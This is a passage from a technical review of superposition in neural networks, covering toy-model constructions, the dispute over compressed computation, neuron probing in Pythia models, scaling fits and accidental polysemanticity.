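Short-term memory for a list has to keep several items active at once. If each item is a pattern over many units, the combined pattern may be ambiguous, which psychologists call the superposition catastrophe. For example, suppose four words have the patterns 1100, 0011, 1010 and 0101. Each word is easy to identify on its own, but the first two add up to 1111, and so do the last two, so you can't tell from the sum which pair is in memory.

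In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues trained a recurrent network, whose units feed their activations back into the network, to hold several words at once. The network developed units that responded to a single letter or word, and it had more of them when it had to hold more words together. According to the University of Bristol's press release about the study, *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014), each unit responded to many different words when the network had to store only one word at a time.

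This fits the toy models, in which sharing is less useful as more features become active together. But networks can sometimes hold several items without selective units. In a follow-up paper, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues note that an earlier network by Botvinick and Plaut had recalled lists of letters using distributed codes. They trained similar networks on vocabularies of 30 or 300 words, drawn from 1,000 possible three-part words. Networks trained on either vocabulary learned to recall lists of familiar words, but only those trained on 300 words could recall lists of new words, and these had developed selective units. So the need to generalise also seems to affect how selective the units become.

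These memory networks had enough units to use selective ones for the parts of words. Those in the follow-up had 200 hidden units for words built from only 30 different parts. They therefore don't show what a network would do if its items often occurred together and it had too few units to keep them apart.

### What counts as an error

All the toy models use squared error. Elhage and colleagues, like Guo and colleagues, penalise every error in rebuilding the list of features, while Scherlis and colleagues penalise errors in a single total. All three groups decide in advance what the features are and how much each one matters. A language model's loss instead depends on how well it predicts the next token. Misreading a feature may have no effect on that prediction or may ruin it, and the harm may depend on which other features are present.

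If an error on an input with both French and dog counts c times as much as an error from leaving dog out, and the two features are independent, sharing has an expected loss of 2cp². This is lower than the loss from omission as long as c is below 1/(2p). To reverse the result, collisions would have to count more than ten times as much at p = 0.05, and more than 5,000 times as much for features that each appear on one input in 10,000. Sharing therefore has a large advantage for rare, independent features even if squared error is a poor measure of the harm. The advantage is much less secure for features that often occur together, because making both rarer doesn't help if each still appears in most of the other's contexts.

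## How much can a network compute with shared neurons?

A network has to combine features into new ones, as well as store them so that their values stay readable. To predict the word "chien", for example, a model might use a feature for texts that are in French and mention a dog. The fifth premise of the economic explanation is that networks can compute such combinations without giving each its own neuron.

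### Storing features and combining them

Suppose that French and dog are each 1 when present and 0 when absent. A purely linear readout can't compute "French and dog". Its reading for both features together is the sum of its readings for each alone, so if it gives 0 for each alone, it must also give 0 for both. A single neuron can do it, because

ReLU(French + dog − 1)

is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. But this takes a neuron for every combination, and F features form F(F − 1)/2 pairs. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion.

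A result from Li and colleagues shows that storage is not the main obstacle. They gave every pair its own neuron, which adds the readings of two features and applies a cutoff. They then worked out how wide the stored vector must be for every neuron to give the right answer. With random directions, a random set of active features and the best cutoff, the width is

m ≈ k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(F − k)))²

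For a million features with 100 present, a vector width of about 20,600 is enough to make all 500 billion combinations readable. That is three times the 6,900 needed to read the features one by one, but reading all the combinations this way would take 500 billion neurons.

### A construction with random subsets

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, describe a layer that computes "A and B" for every pair of features with far fewer neurons. It works as follows:

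1. Connect each feature to each neuron with a small probability q, and give every connection a weight of 1.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1 and a ReLU. A neuron is then active only when at least two of its features are present, and its activation is the number present minus one.
3. To read "A and B", average the activations of all the neurons that connect to both A and B.

Take 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and q = 0.05. Each feature connects to about 500 neurons, and any two features have about 25 neurons in common. If five features are present, the typical reading for "A and B" depends on whether A and B are among them:

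- **Both present.** All 25 neurons have an activation of at least 1. Each of the three other present features connects to about one in twenty of these neurons, which raises the average to 1.15.
- **Only A present.** A neuron is active only if it also connects to one of the four other present features. The average is 0.2.
- **Neither present.** A neuron is active only if it connects to at least two of the five present features. The average is 0.02.

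The errors come from other present features that happen to connect to the same neurons. These errors can only raise a reading, so the reading is never below 1 when both features are present. A cutoff of 0.9 almost always gives the right answer. The layer computes about 50 combinations per neuron.

These averages don't depend on the total number of features, so they would be the same with 100,000 features and five present. With more pairs, it would be more likely that some pair's connections overlap badly with the features present, but protecting against this takes only slightly more neurons. The number of features present matters much more. If A were present with 20 other features but without B, the average reading for "A and B" would be 1, and the cutoff would no longer work.

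Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features, a width of order (log F)⁸/ε² is enough to keep every reading within ε of the right answer for every combination of active features. This guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest because, as Shi and colleagues point out, (log₂F)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features, before dividing by ε². A layer that can tolerate occasional errors may need far fewer neurons, as in the example.

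The example also assumes that every feature arrives on its own input line. In a transformer, a neuron reads its features from the residual stream, where their directions overlap. We can still build the layer by making each neuron's weight vector the sum of its features' readout directions, but the neuron then picks up interference through all of these readouts. Hänni and colleagues' theorem for this case gives a width of about √F/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract states a larger width, F^(2/3), and the width of its multi-layer networks also grows at this rate. For a million features, √F is 1,000 and F^(2/3) is 10,000.

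### Correcting errors between layers

A network with many layers uses the results of one layer as the inputs to the next, so small errors can grow. If each layer doubled the error, an error of 0.01 would reach 0.64 after six layers.

For features that are either 0 or 1, rounding can remove small errors. Two ReLU neurons can round a reading x, since

ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

is 0 whenever x is below 0.25 and 1 whenever x is above 0.75. Rounding every feature separately would take two neurons per feature, which would defeat the purpose of sharing. Hänni and colleagues instead round random combinations of features. Their correction layer takes features stored in superposition and returns the same features with less interference. It works as long as F is no more than about m^1.5.

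Networks can carry out many steps of logic in superposition by alternating layers that compute with layers that correct errors. For L steps on F features, with at most k active at each step, the network has 2L layers and a width of about F^(2/3)k², again ignoring logarithmic factors. It gives the right answer on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this result is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

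Error correction needs a clear gap between the readings of present and absent features. Hänni and colleagues show that if this gap can be arbitrarily small, features A and B may each be readable with a cutoff while no further layer can make "A and B" readable. They also mention weak evidence that language models correct errors. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, researchers found regions around the activation vectors where small changes hardly affect the output.

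### What the parameters have to specify

The random construction always performs the same task, which is to compute every pair. A trained model has to compute particular combinations, such as the first names and surnames of real people, and its parameters have to determine which ones. Adler and Shavit (2024) use this fact in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* to derive an upper limit on how many features a network can compute.

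Their basic argument relies on counting functions. Suppose we fix a network's architecture and change only its parameters. If the parameters contain B bits, they have at most 2^B settings, and the network computes one function at each setting. A network that can be set to compute any of N functions therefore needs at least log₂N bits. For example, three features can be arranged in six ways. Two bits have only four settings, so a network that can produce any of the six arrangements needs at least three bits.

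Suppose a network has to compute F′ new features, each of which is "A and B" for some pair of existing features. With a million existing features, there are about 500 billion possible pairs, so specifying one takes about 39 bits, and specifying pairs for a million new features takes about 39 million bits. In general, the parameters must store on the order of F′ log F′ bits.

Adler and Shavit prove that this growth rate also holds for networks that get a fixed share of inputs wrong, as long as that share is below one half. They select functions that differ from one another on many inputs, like the codewords of an error-correcting code, so a network that is right often enough can match only one of them.

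A layer with m inputs and m neurons has m² weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are constant, the whole network has of order m² bits. It can therefore compute at most of order

m² ÷ log m

new features. At a width of 4,096, this is 16.8 million ÷ 12, or about 1.4 million, if we use logarithms to base 2 and ignore the constants. That makes about 340 new features per neuron. Doubling the width raises the limit to about 5.2 million.

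The number of features that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, much faster than the number it can compute, which grows less than quadratically. Adler and Shavit's limit on computation applies even when only two features are active at a time. In that case, directions can overlap by as much as 0.2 and still be read with a cutoff, and by the formula for random directions, a layer of width 4,096 has room for about 6 × 10¹⁷ of them.

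We can estimate the constants for a real layer. If each parameter stores 2 bits, as Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B could specify about 9 million combinations at 39 bits each, or about 630 per neuron. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the layer does nothing else and that training can use all of its capacity this way.

Sharing therefore saves neurons but still requires parameters, because every new combination takes 39 bits whether or not it has its own neuron.

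### Conditions on the limit

Adler and Shavit's limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any function in a large family. A particular function may need far fewer neurons. For a million features, the random construction computes 500 billion combinations. Applying the limit to that number would require about 4.4 million neurons, ignoring constants, but Hänni and colleagues' construction needs a width that grows only as √F. The results are compatible because "compute every pair" is a single function that takes few bits to specify. A later layer that used only some of these combinations would need parameters to pick them out.

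The limit of m²/log m also depends on the order of the outputs, because Adler and Shavit count two networks as different if they compute the same combinations in a different order. Without this requirement, they can prove only that a network with errors needs on the order of F′ bits, which would raise the limit to about m². More layers or more usable bits per weight would also raise it. Shi and colleagues point out that the share of errors is measured only on inputs where one of the requested combinations is present. If it were measured on every possible pair of active features, a network that always output "absent" could be right nearly all the time.

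Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit, with width of order √F′ × log F′ and of order F′ log² F′ parameters. The paper's abstract gives the width as √(F′ log F′), which would match the lower bound, but the construction in the body needs the larger width. For a million new features, the larger width is about 4.5 times the lower bound, ignoring constants.

Adler and Shavit's main method assigns a random set of neurons to each new feature. The features "French" and "dog" both connect to the set for "French and dog", and a bias of −1 keeps these neurons inactive unless both features are present. The sets overlap, but rounding removes the resulting noise completely, so the network can repeat the process through any number of layers. The method works well when each existing feature contributes to few new ones. For features that contribute to more than the fourth root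 of F′, or about 32 when F′ is a million, they use other methods, including one close to the random construction.

The construction assumes that at most two existing features are active at once. Allowing k active features multiplies the width by a factor of order k × 2^k × log F. With ten active features, k × 2^k is 10,240, and with the hundreds that the Sonnet dictionaries suggest, the width becomes impractically large. The construction shows that the limit is nearly tight for very sparse inputs, but it can't explain how a language model computes with hundreds of features at once.

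### Does training find shared circuits?

A mathematical construction only proves that suitable weights exist. Checking whether "A and B" is readable from a trained network's activations is too weak a test for such weights, because Hänni and colleagues show that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights also makes every pair readable.

We can read "A and B" from a random layer by adding the activations of the neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign, subtracting the activations of the others, and rescaling. When both features are present, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite sign partly cancel, so the same-sign group is more active on average. When only one feature is present, the two groups have the same average activation and the reading is close to zero. Because this works with random weights, being able to read a combination from a layer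 is not evidence that the network learned it or uses it.

Elhage and colleagues provided an early trained example in 2022. They gave a network features with positive and negative values and trained it to output the absolute value of each. This can't be done without a nonlinear function, and two neurons per feature are enough, because

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The network had fewer neurons than features. When the features were sparse, it shared neurons among them. The researchers traced how several neurons together computed one output, and found one way the network limited interference. One neuron might push up the output for an unrelated feature, while another pushed the same output down by more. The total was then negative, and a ReLU on the output turned it into zero.

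Networks trained to compute combinations of features have learned several kinds of solution. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks to compute "A and B" for every pair of inputs with a limited number of neurons. He describes their circuits as dense, unlike the sparse random connections of Hänni and colleagues. Adler and Shavit report that later work found their method, which assigns a set of neurons to each new feature, in small networks trained by gradient descent.

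### The dispute over compressed computation

The most closely studied example is a toy model that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its task is to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features, with values between −1 and 1, using only 50 neurons. An obvious solution is to give 50 features a neuron each and output zero for the rest. For each ignored feature, zero is correct half the time, when the feature is negative. When it is positive, the average squared error is 1/3. The average error is therefore 1/6 for an ignored feature and 1/12, or about 0.083, across all 100. The trained network had a lower loss than this and treated all the features similarly, which Braun and colleagues took as evidence that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

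Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a detail of the architecture. The network places the 100 features along fixed random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection adds its input to its output. Since the directions overlap slightly, each feature's output receives small amounts of the other features through this connection, and the neurons can lower the loss by cancelling them. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the neurons' task is equivalent to producing

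y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where x is the list of feature values and the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. The term Mx mixes the features together and is purely linear.

Several experiments suggested that this term was the source of the advantage. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, networks trained on sparse inputs no longer beat the obvious solution. When they trained a network with the mixing term and then continued training without it, the loss immediately rose to that of the obvious solution. So the network still needed the term after training had found a good way of computing the ReLUs. Larger random mixing terms gave lower losses, up to a typical entry size of about 0.03, which is also the typical overlap between random directions in 1,000 dimensions.

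Their explanation is incomplete, because the weights they built by hand from M alone also beat the obvious solution but didn't match the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the loss curves come from single training runs. Even so, the experiment with M = 0 is strong evidence that the original result didn't show 50 neurons computing 100 ReLUs.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection and changed the loss. Heimersheim also worked on both earlier studies. With two features active on average, a network trained on squared error again computed half the features and ignored the rest. When they trained with the fourth power of the error, the network computed all 100 features about equally well. Its fourth-power loss was about 28 times lower than that of the obvious solution.

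This network's outputs are weighted sums of the neurons' activations, with no ReLU or cutoff afterwards, which helps explain why squared error doesn't favour sharing. A 100-by-100 table can list the outputs when each feature is active alone with value 1. The ideal table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With 50 neurons, the table's rank is at most 50, so its total squared difference from the ideal table is at least 50. The obvious solution already reaches this minimum, so sharing can't improve on it when features are active one at a time.

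Measuring error by the fourth power instead of the square can favor a network that spreads small errors over many outputs. For example, a network could output every feature at half strength, with errors of about 0.05 on each of the other 99 outputs. Its squared error would be 0.5 per feature, the same as for the obvious solution, but its fourth-power error would be only about 0.06 per feature, compared with 0.5. Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network may have shared neurons under squared error because it has a ReLU on its outputs, which can remove many small errors.

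Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that each feature in their trained network strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. Weights to neurons outside a feature's set are slightly negative, so the ReLU keeps those neurons at zero. The network computes its outputs from these sets with a nearly optimal linear readout. When the researchers moved one feature's activations onto another feature's set of the same size, the second feature always had the largest output. The network's outputs are only about 0.81 of the correct value, which reduces interference with the many inactive features.

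They then tested this description by building networks from it. A network that kept the trained sets but replaced all the weights with a rule containing three adjustable numbers had only 1.13 times the trained network's loss. Hand-designed sets worked equally well if they were all the same size, each neuron belonged to the same number of them, and they overlapped as little as possible. Random sets gave nearly twice the trained network's loss. The exact choice of sets therefore seems to matter little, as long as they overlap evenly.

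This is good evidence that a small network can learn to compute more functions than it has neurons. The solution resembles the random construction, but the task is easier in that each output depends on one feature rather than a combination of two. The network also computes only two functions per neuron. A larger version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons spread its errors evenly too, but the researchers didn't examine how it worked.

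Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found that the loss had a similar effect in 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons. They calculated how many features can be active at once before a linear readout with a cutoff can no longer reliably read all of them. For networks trained with squared error, this limit fell to one. With fourth-power error, it rose from about 4.5 in the narrowest networks to 10.5 in the widest. But the advantage of training over random directions shrank from 42 per cent to 18 per cent as the networks got wider.

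Language models aren't trained with either of these losses. They output a probability for every token, so a task with probabilities as outputs is a closer comparison. In *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a small ReLU network to assign probability to a few tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its residual stream. The network gave each token a small set of neurons, much like the sets that fourth-power loss produces. Gibson compares the network to a Bloom filter, a data structure that records the items in a collection by marking several positions for each. He doesn't have a complete explanation of how the network works.

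Recalling facts also requires a model to combine features. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a network built by hand that uses shared neurons to recognise valid pairs of first names and surnames. A network later trained on the same task only partly used the same mechanism.

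## What do trained models show about shared neurons?

Researchers choose the features in a toy network, but in a language model they have to pick a property that people can recognise, label it in a large amount of text and look for neurons that respond to it.

### Reading a feature from a few neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes for more than 100 features in seven models from the open Pythia family, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, parts of speech and facts about people. Each probe was a linear classifier that used the activations of a layer's neurons to predict whether a feature was present. The researchers limited each probe to at most k neurons and lowered k from 256 to 1.

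A feature that a single neuron can detect may have its own neuron. If a probe needs several neurons to detect a feature, the feature may be spread over shared neurons, or it may be a combination of simpler features. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular sports, for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A probe for living female footballers would need three of these neurons, even if each represented only one feature.

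Their clearest example of sharing involves compound words. The models receive "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something different from the separate words. The probes had to distinguish each of 21 such phrases from phrases containing only one of its words, such as "national security". For every phrase, many individual neurons made this distinction almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Of its 20 strongest responses in ten billion tokens of text, 16 were to German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher who looked only at those 20 would have thought the neuron far more specialised than it is.

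Several neurons of this kind can together identify a phrase that none of them can identify alone. Suppose three neurons respond to "social security", no two of them share any other phrase, and each has an activation of 1 for every phrase it responds to. Their activations add up to 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for any other phrase, so a cutoff of 2 identifies "social security". Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that worked much like this. Some unrelated text activated individual neurons more strongly than "social security" did, but the sum of the three activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

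Two-word phrases are unusually easy to store in shared neurons. Only one such phrase can end at a given token, so two phrases are never active together and never interfere with each other. In the toy models, too, sharing caused the least interference when features were never active together.

Gurnee and colleagues compared how well single neurons and random directions in the same layer detect phrases, and the 50 best neurons did better than the 50 best directions from a random set. They would have done no better if these neurons were polysemantic only because training had rotated the features arbitrarily. The researchers also looked for large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive until a whole phrase is present. This combination is suited to detecting many phrases with shared neurons, and it was strongest in roughly the first quarter of the layers. The weights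 are indirect evidence, because other kinds of computation might produce similar ones.

### A neuron for French text

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that appear to be monosemantic. One is active almost only on French text. Another responds to the keyword "return" in the programming language Go but not in others.

Researchers measured how much a model depends on its French neuron by setting the neuron's activation to zero on every token. In the model with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, this raised the prediction loss on French text by an average of 8 per cent. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, removing one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent. The loss on text in other languages hardly changed. The larger model probably has other ways to detect French, perhaps including other French neurons, but removing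 one neuron can't show what they are.

These results match the pattern in the toy models, where common and important features get their own neurons and rare ones share. But it is very hard to prove that a neuron is monosemantic. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and it may respond to something so rare that a sample of text would miss it. A rare feature that almost never occurs in French text could share the neuron with little interference.

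Single neurons matched features somewhat better in larger models, but the match changed little for parts of speech and compound words. Some features may become harder to find in one neuron as models grow. For example, a larger model might replace a small model's single neuron for words in capitals with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

### Why this was not a count

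Gurnee and colleagues believed they had found the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model, but they did not claim to have identified more features than neurons. They point out that studying a single neuron can show that it is polysemantic, but showing conclusively that a layer has more features than neurons requires identifying more features than the layer has neurons. They had tested little more than 100 features, and even the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons in each layer.

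To argue that models have more features than neurons, they pointed to the many rare things that text mentions. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and, they argue, can probably recognise more people than that. Most names take up several tokens, so recognising one requires a nonlinear step that combines them. The argument is plausible, but a model can represent people by combining features, so it may need fewer features than the number of people it can recognise. The experiments covered only yes-or-no properties in a single family of models, all trained on the same data.

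### Predicting loss from width

If a model stores many overlapping features, interference between them should cause part of its prediction loss, and this part should be smaller in wider models. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) worked out how quickly it should fall as width increases.

When a single feature is active with value 1, the squared error in reading an absent feature is the square of the overlap between their directions. By the reasoning behind the Welch bound, this averages about 1/m when the directions are well spread out and F is much larger than m. Adding up the errors for all the absent features gives a total of about

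(F − 1) ÷ m

so doubling the width halves the loss. If several features are active, their contributions add up to a larger total that is still proportional to 1/m. According to Liu and colleagues, the ReLU and the biases in the readout don't change this rate.

If a layer instead gave m features their own dimensions and dropped the rest, its loss would be proportional to the combined frequency of the dropped features. When there are very many features and the frequency of the nth most common one is proportional to 1/n^α, with α above 1, this loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the layer's width would lower the loss by only 13 per cent.

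Liu and colleagues tested both predictions in the compression network of Elhage and colleagues. They used weight decay, a standard way to shrink weights during training, to control the amount of sharing. Strong weight decay left most features without a direction, while reversing it pushed every direction towards length one. In networks that represented all the features, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for many frequency distributions. It fell faster when the frequencies were very uneven, with α above about 1.5.

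They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used the directions with which the output layer scores tokens. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly proportional to 1/m. To compare the models' losses with the prediction, they fitted the formula

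loss = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part that doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of the text itself. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width reduces the first term by 47 per cent instead of 50. For Chinchilla, an earlier series of models, they calculated an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. The loss in that series falls as the number of parameters to the power 0.35, and the number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52, which gives 0.35 × 2.52 ≈ 0.88.

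The Chinchilla calculation also points to a weakness in the evidence. Wider models usually have more layers and more parameters too, so any theory that correctly relates loss to the number of parameters would predict the same exponent for width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from the processing in the transformer's layers, and suppose that this part falls at a similar rate because depth and width grow together.

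The measured overlaps are also weak evidence, since random directions have an average squared overlap of about 1/m too. The measurement shows that the token directions are well spread out, but not that anyone could recover a feature from them. Tokens are convenient because their number and frequencies are known, but few of a model's concepts correspond to a single token. The output layer also reads from the residual stream, so the results don't directly concern feed-forward neurons. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fit doesn't identify what causes the loss to fall across the whole network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers vary the width or the feature statistics.

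### A transformer with no sign of a shortage

Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, looked for superposition in PatchTST, a transformer that processes series of measurements, such as weather readings or electricity use, rather than language. It forecasts each series by cutting it into short stretches and treating each stretch as a token. Yıldırım trained single-layer versions with 32 to 256 feed-forward neurons and a residual stream half as wide as the feed-forward layer. On eight standard benchmarks, their forecasts were broadly comparable to published results for a three-layer version.

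Yıldırım fitted sparse autoencoders to the neurons' activations, with half as many latents as neurons, the same number or four times as many, then replaced the activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions and measured the change in forecast error. If the neurons held many overlapping features, the largest autoencoder should have preserved the forecasts much better than the smallest, but the difference averaged only 0.214 per cent. Multiplying each of the ten most active latents by five also changed the forecasts by only about 0.03 on average, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

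This result is partly due to how well the smallest dictionary already worked. It raised the forecast error by at most 3.3 per cent, and in about a third of the tests it lowered the error slightly, so a larger dictionary had little room to do better. The rate of dead latents is less convincing evidence, because more than half of the largest dictionary was dead in only three of the 32 tests, all on road traffic, and no more than 7 per cent was dead in the others. The extra latents did make the reconstructions more accurate, but Yıldırım argues that what they captured made no difference to the forecasts.

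The study examined only one part of a very small model, and Yıldırım doesn't claim that the model is free of superposition. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that every successful transformer depends heavily on superposition. It is consistent with the economic explanation, which predicts superposition only when a task has more useful features than the network has room for. Simple linear models are competitive on these benchmarks, so the task may need very few features.

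### Estimates of features per dimension

Several papers report more features than dimensions in language models, but they count different things. Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet. If there are more directions than dimensions, some must overlap, but the overlaps need not be small. The latents Guha cites therefore don't establish his conclusion that nearly perpendicular packing is an observed property of trained models. A latent that combines San Francisco and prison, as in the Alcatraz example, has an overlap of 0.71 with each of the two features. Researchers also choose how many latents a dictionary has.

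*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tries to reduce this dependence on dictionary size by weighting latents according to their activity. Its entropy-based measure counts a hundred equally active latents as a hundred features, but a latent that is hardly ever active adds much less than one. The paper applies this measure to existing dictionaries for the smallest Pythia model. In one early feed-forward layer, 21,000 latents were active on the sample, which the measure reduced to 5,600 effective features. The paper reports twentyfold compression in that layer, and the effective feature count falls towards the middle of the model. These estimates still depend on the dictionaries, which may split features or miss them. They also give little weight to rare features, which are the ones that should share neurons according to the economic explanation.

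*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) uses a different method, which detects a feature without a dictionary by checking whether certain coordinates of the activation vector are positive or negative. It reports tens to hundreds of thousands of features per model in vectors with 2,560 to 5,120 coordinates. Each feature's pattern typically covers 15 to 106 coordinates, depending on the model. But the number of possible sign patterns is vast, and many could come from combinations of a smaller set of features. The paper does not present its results as refuting superposition.

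### The missing count

Shi and colleagues define a layer's packing degree as the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder can recover to within a stated tolerance, divided by the layer's width m. A value above 1 would show that the layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions. In the earlier example with French and dog in opposite directions, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU readout if both features are rare, but zero with a linear readout and a strict tolerance.

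According to Shi and colleagues' September 2026 survey, no study had shown that any of the trained networks it covers held more recoverable features than dimensions for a stated list of features, tolerance and type of readout.

Researchers would first need a list of more than m features, with labels that don't come from the model. This is possible in principle because Garg and colleagues define a feature's value so that it depends only on the text. The features must also vary largely independently. Otherwise, someone could write down ten properties, add hundreds of combinations such as "French or about dogs", and recover the whole list from ten dimensions.

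The tolerance has to suit rare features. Suppose a phrase appears on one token in 10,000, and a readout detects every occurrence but also gives one false alarm per 10,000 tokens. The readout's R² is then about zero. To reach 0.9, it would have to reduce false alarms to about one per 100,000 tokens.

The choice of readout limits what the test can show. A linear readout of F uncorrelated features from m dimensions has an average R² of at most m/F, so it can recover at most m/0.9 features with an R² of 0.9 each, about 11 per cent more than the number of dimensions. Only a nonlinear readout, such as one with a cutoff, could show a much higher packing degree. But a more powerful readout might compute a feature itself instead of finding it in the activations. Hänni and colleagues showed that pairs of features can be readable even from a layer with random weights, so researchers should run the same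 test on an untrained network. They should also run it on the layer's inputs to learn what the neurons contribute.

The test must also estimate the features' directions and check that they overlap. Feature capacity can help, but *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) recommends checking each direction's length separately. A direction with almost no length has a capacity of 1, the same as a fully represented feature, if it is perpendicular to all the others.

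Common two-word phrases might be a good place to start, because a computer can label them automatically. A list of 5,000 phrases would be long enough for a layer of 2,048 neurons in the smallest Pythia model. If the rarest phrase appeared once in a million tokens, collecting 1,000 examples of it would take a billion tokens, which is practical for a model of this size. A positive result would show that the layer's activations contain more features than the layer has neurons. To find out whether the model uses those features, researchers would also have to change them individually and measure the effect on the model's predictions.

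## Is scarcity the cause, or would neurons be shared anyway?

Counting features could show that a layer has more features than neurons, but it wouldn't explain why a particular neuron responds to several of them. The sixth premise of the economic explanation is that training produces shared neurons because they relieve a shortage. Features might instead share a neuron by accident or because the computation mixes them, and their directions might overlap because the concepts are related.

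### Accidental collisions

Two features can end up sharing a neuron by chance, even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrate this in *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary research report. They took the compression network of Elhage and colleagues, removed its biases and gave it at least as many neurons as features. Every training input had exactly one active feature. They also added L1 regularisation, a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the activations, which favours activation vectors with few non-zero entries.

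Training starts from random weights, so each feature begins with a small weight to every neuron. Two forces then act on the feature's direction w. The reconstruction error makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same strength, λ. Ignoring constant factors and interference from other features, a weight grows only if its size is above

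λ ÷ (1 − |w|²)

where |w| is the length of the direction. With λ = 0.1, this threshold is 0.2 when |w|² is 0.5, and it rises to 0.5 when |w|² is 0.8. As the direction approaches length one, larger and larger weights fall below the threshold and shrink, until only one is left. The neuron with the largest weight at the start is the most likely to keep the feature.

Two unrelated features may start with their largest weights on the same neuron. For any given pair, the chance of this is 1/m. Since F features form F(F − 1)/2 pairs, the expected number of collisions is

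F(F − 1) ÷ 2m.

With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, this gives about 50 collisions. In about half of them, the two weights have the same sign, so each feature raises the other's reading, and training shrinks one or both weights until the conflict is gone. In the other half, the signs are opposite, which causes no error with a ReLU readout, so training leaves the pair in place. The network ends up with about 25 polysemantic neurons, although it has ten neurons for every feature. When Lecomte and colleagues trained networks of different sizes, the number of polysemantic neurons followed this estimate fairly closely.

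Widening the layer removes these collisions only slowly. With 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons, the estimated number of lasting collisions is about 250, and it stays above one until the layer has about 250,000 neurons. If the same process operated in the layer of ten million dedicated neurons considered earlier, about 2.5 million pairs of concepts would share a neuron even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

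The paired features meet both parts of the definition of superposition, since their directions overlap and a ReLU can recover both values. But there are fewer features than dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions did not cause the overlap.

The experiment makes accidental sharing unusually safe, because two features that are never active together can't interfere. A commenter on the report predicted that far fewer neurons would be polysemantic if features sometimes occurred together, and perhaps none if they did so often enough. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should test this. They also acknowledge that L1 regularisation is not very common. According to Shi and colleagues, a later paper by Lecomte and colleagues shows that noise can also preserve accidental collisions, and reports the effect in both simplified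 settings and trained models.

### Sharing without a shortage

In *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, Chan describes several other ways neurons can be polysemantic when features don't outnumber them. In one that he considers especially likely, the best solution would give each feature its own neuron, but training stops at a solution that mixes unrelated features and has only a slightly higher loss.

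Accidental sharing is more likely when features are rare. Two independent features that each appear on one token in 10,000 appear together on only one token in 100 million. Separating them therefore helps on almost no training inputs, and random variation in the training steps may hide the small benefit. In the toy models, common features tended to get their own neurons while rare ones shared, and Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. Scarcity and accidental sharing could each explain this pattern.

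A calculation may also require neurons that respond to more than one input. For example, a network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. Chan trained a network with four neurons to multiply two numbers, and it learned roughly this method, approximating the squares with straight-line pieces. Someone who varied x and y separately would find a neuron that responds when either is large, and might call it polysemantic. Yet the network has twice as many neurons as inputs. Chan notes that we could also call x + y and x − y the natural features, in which case the neurons are not mixing features.

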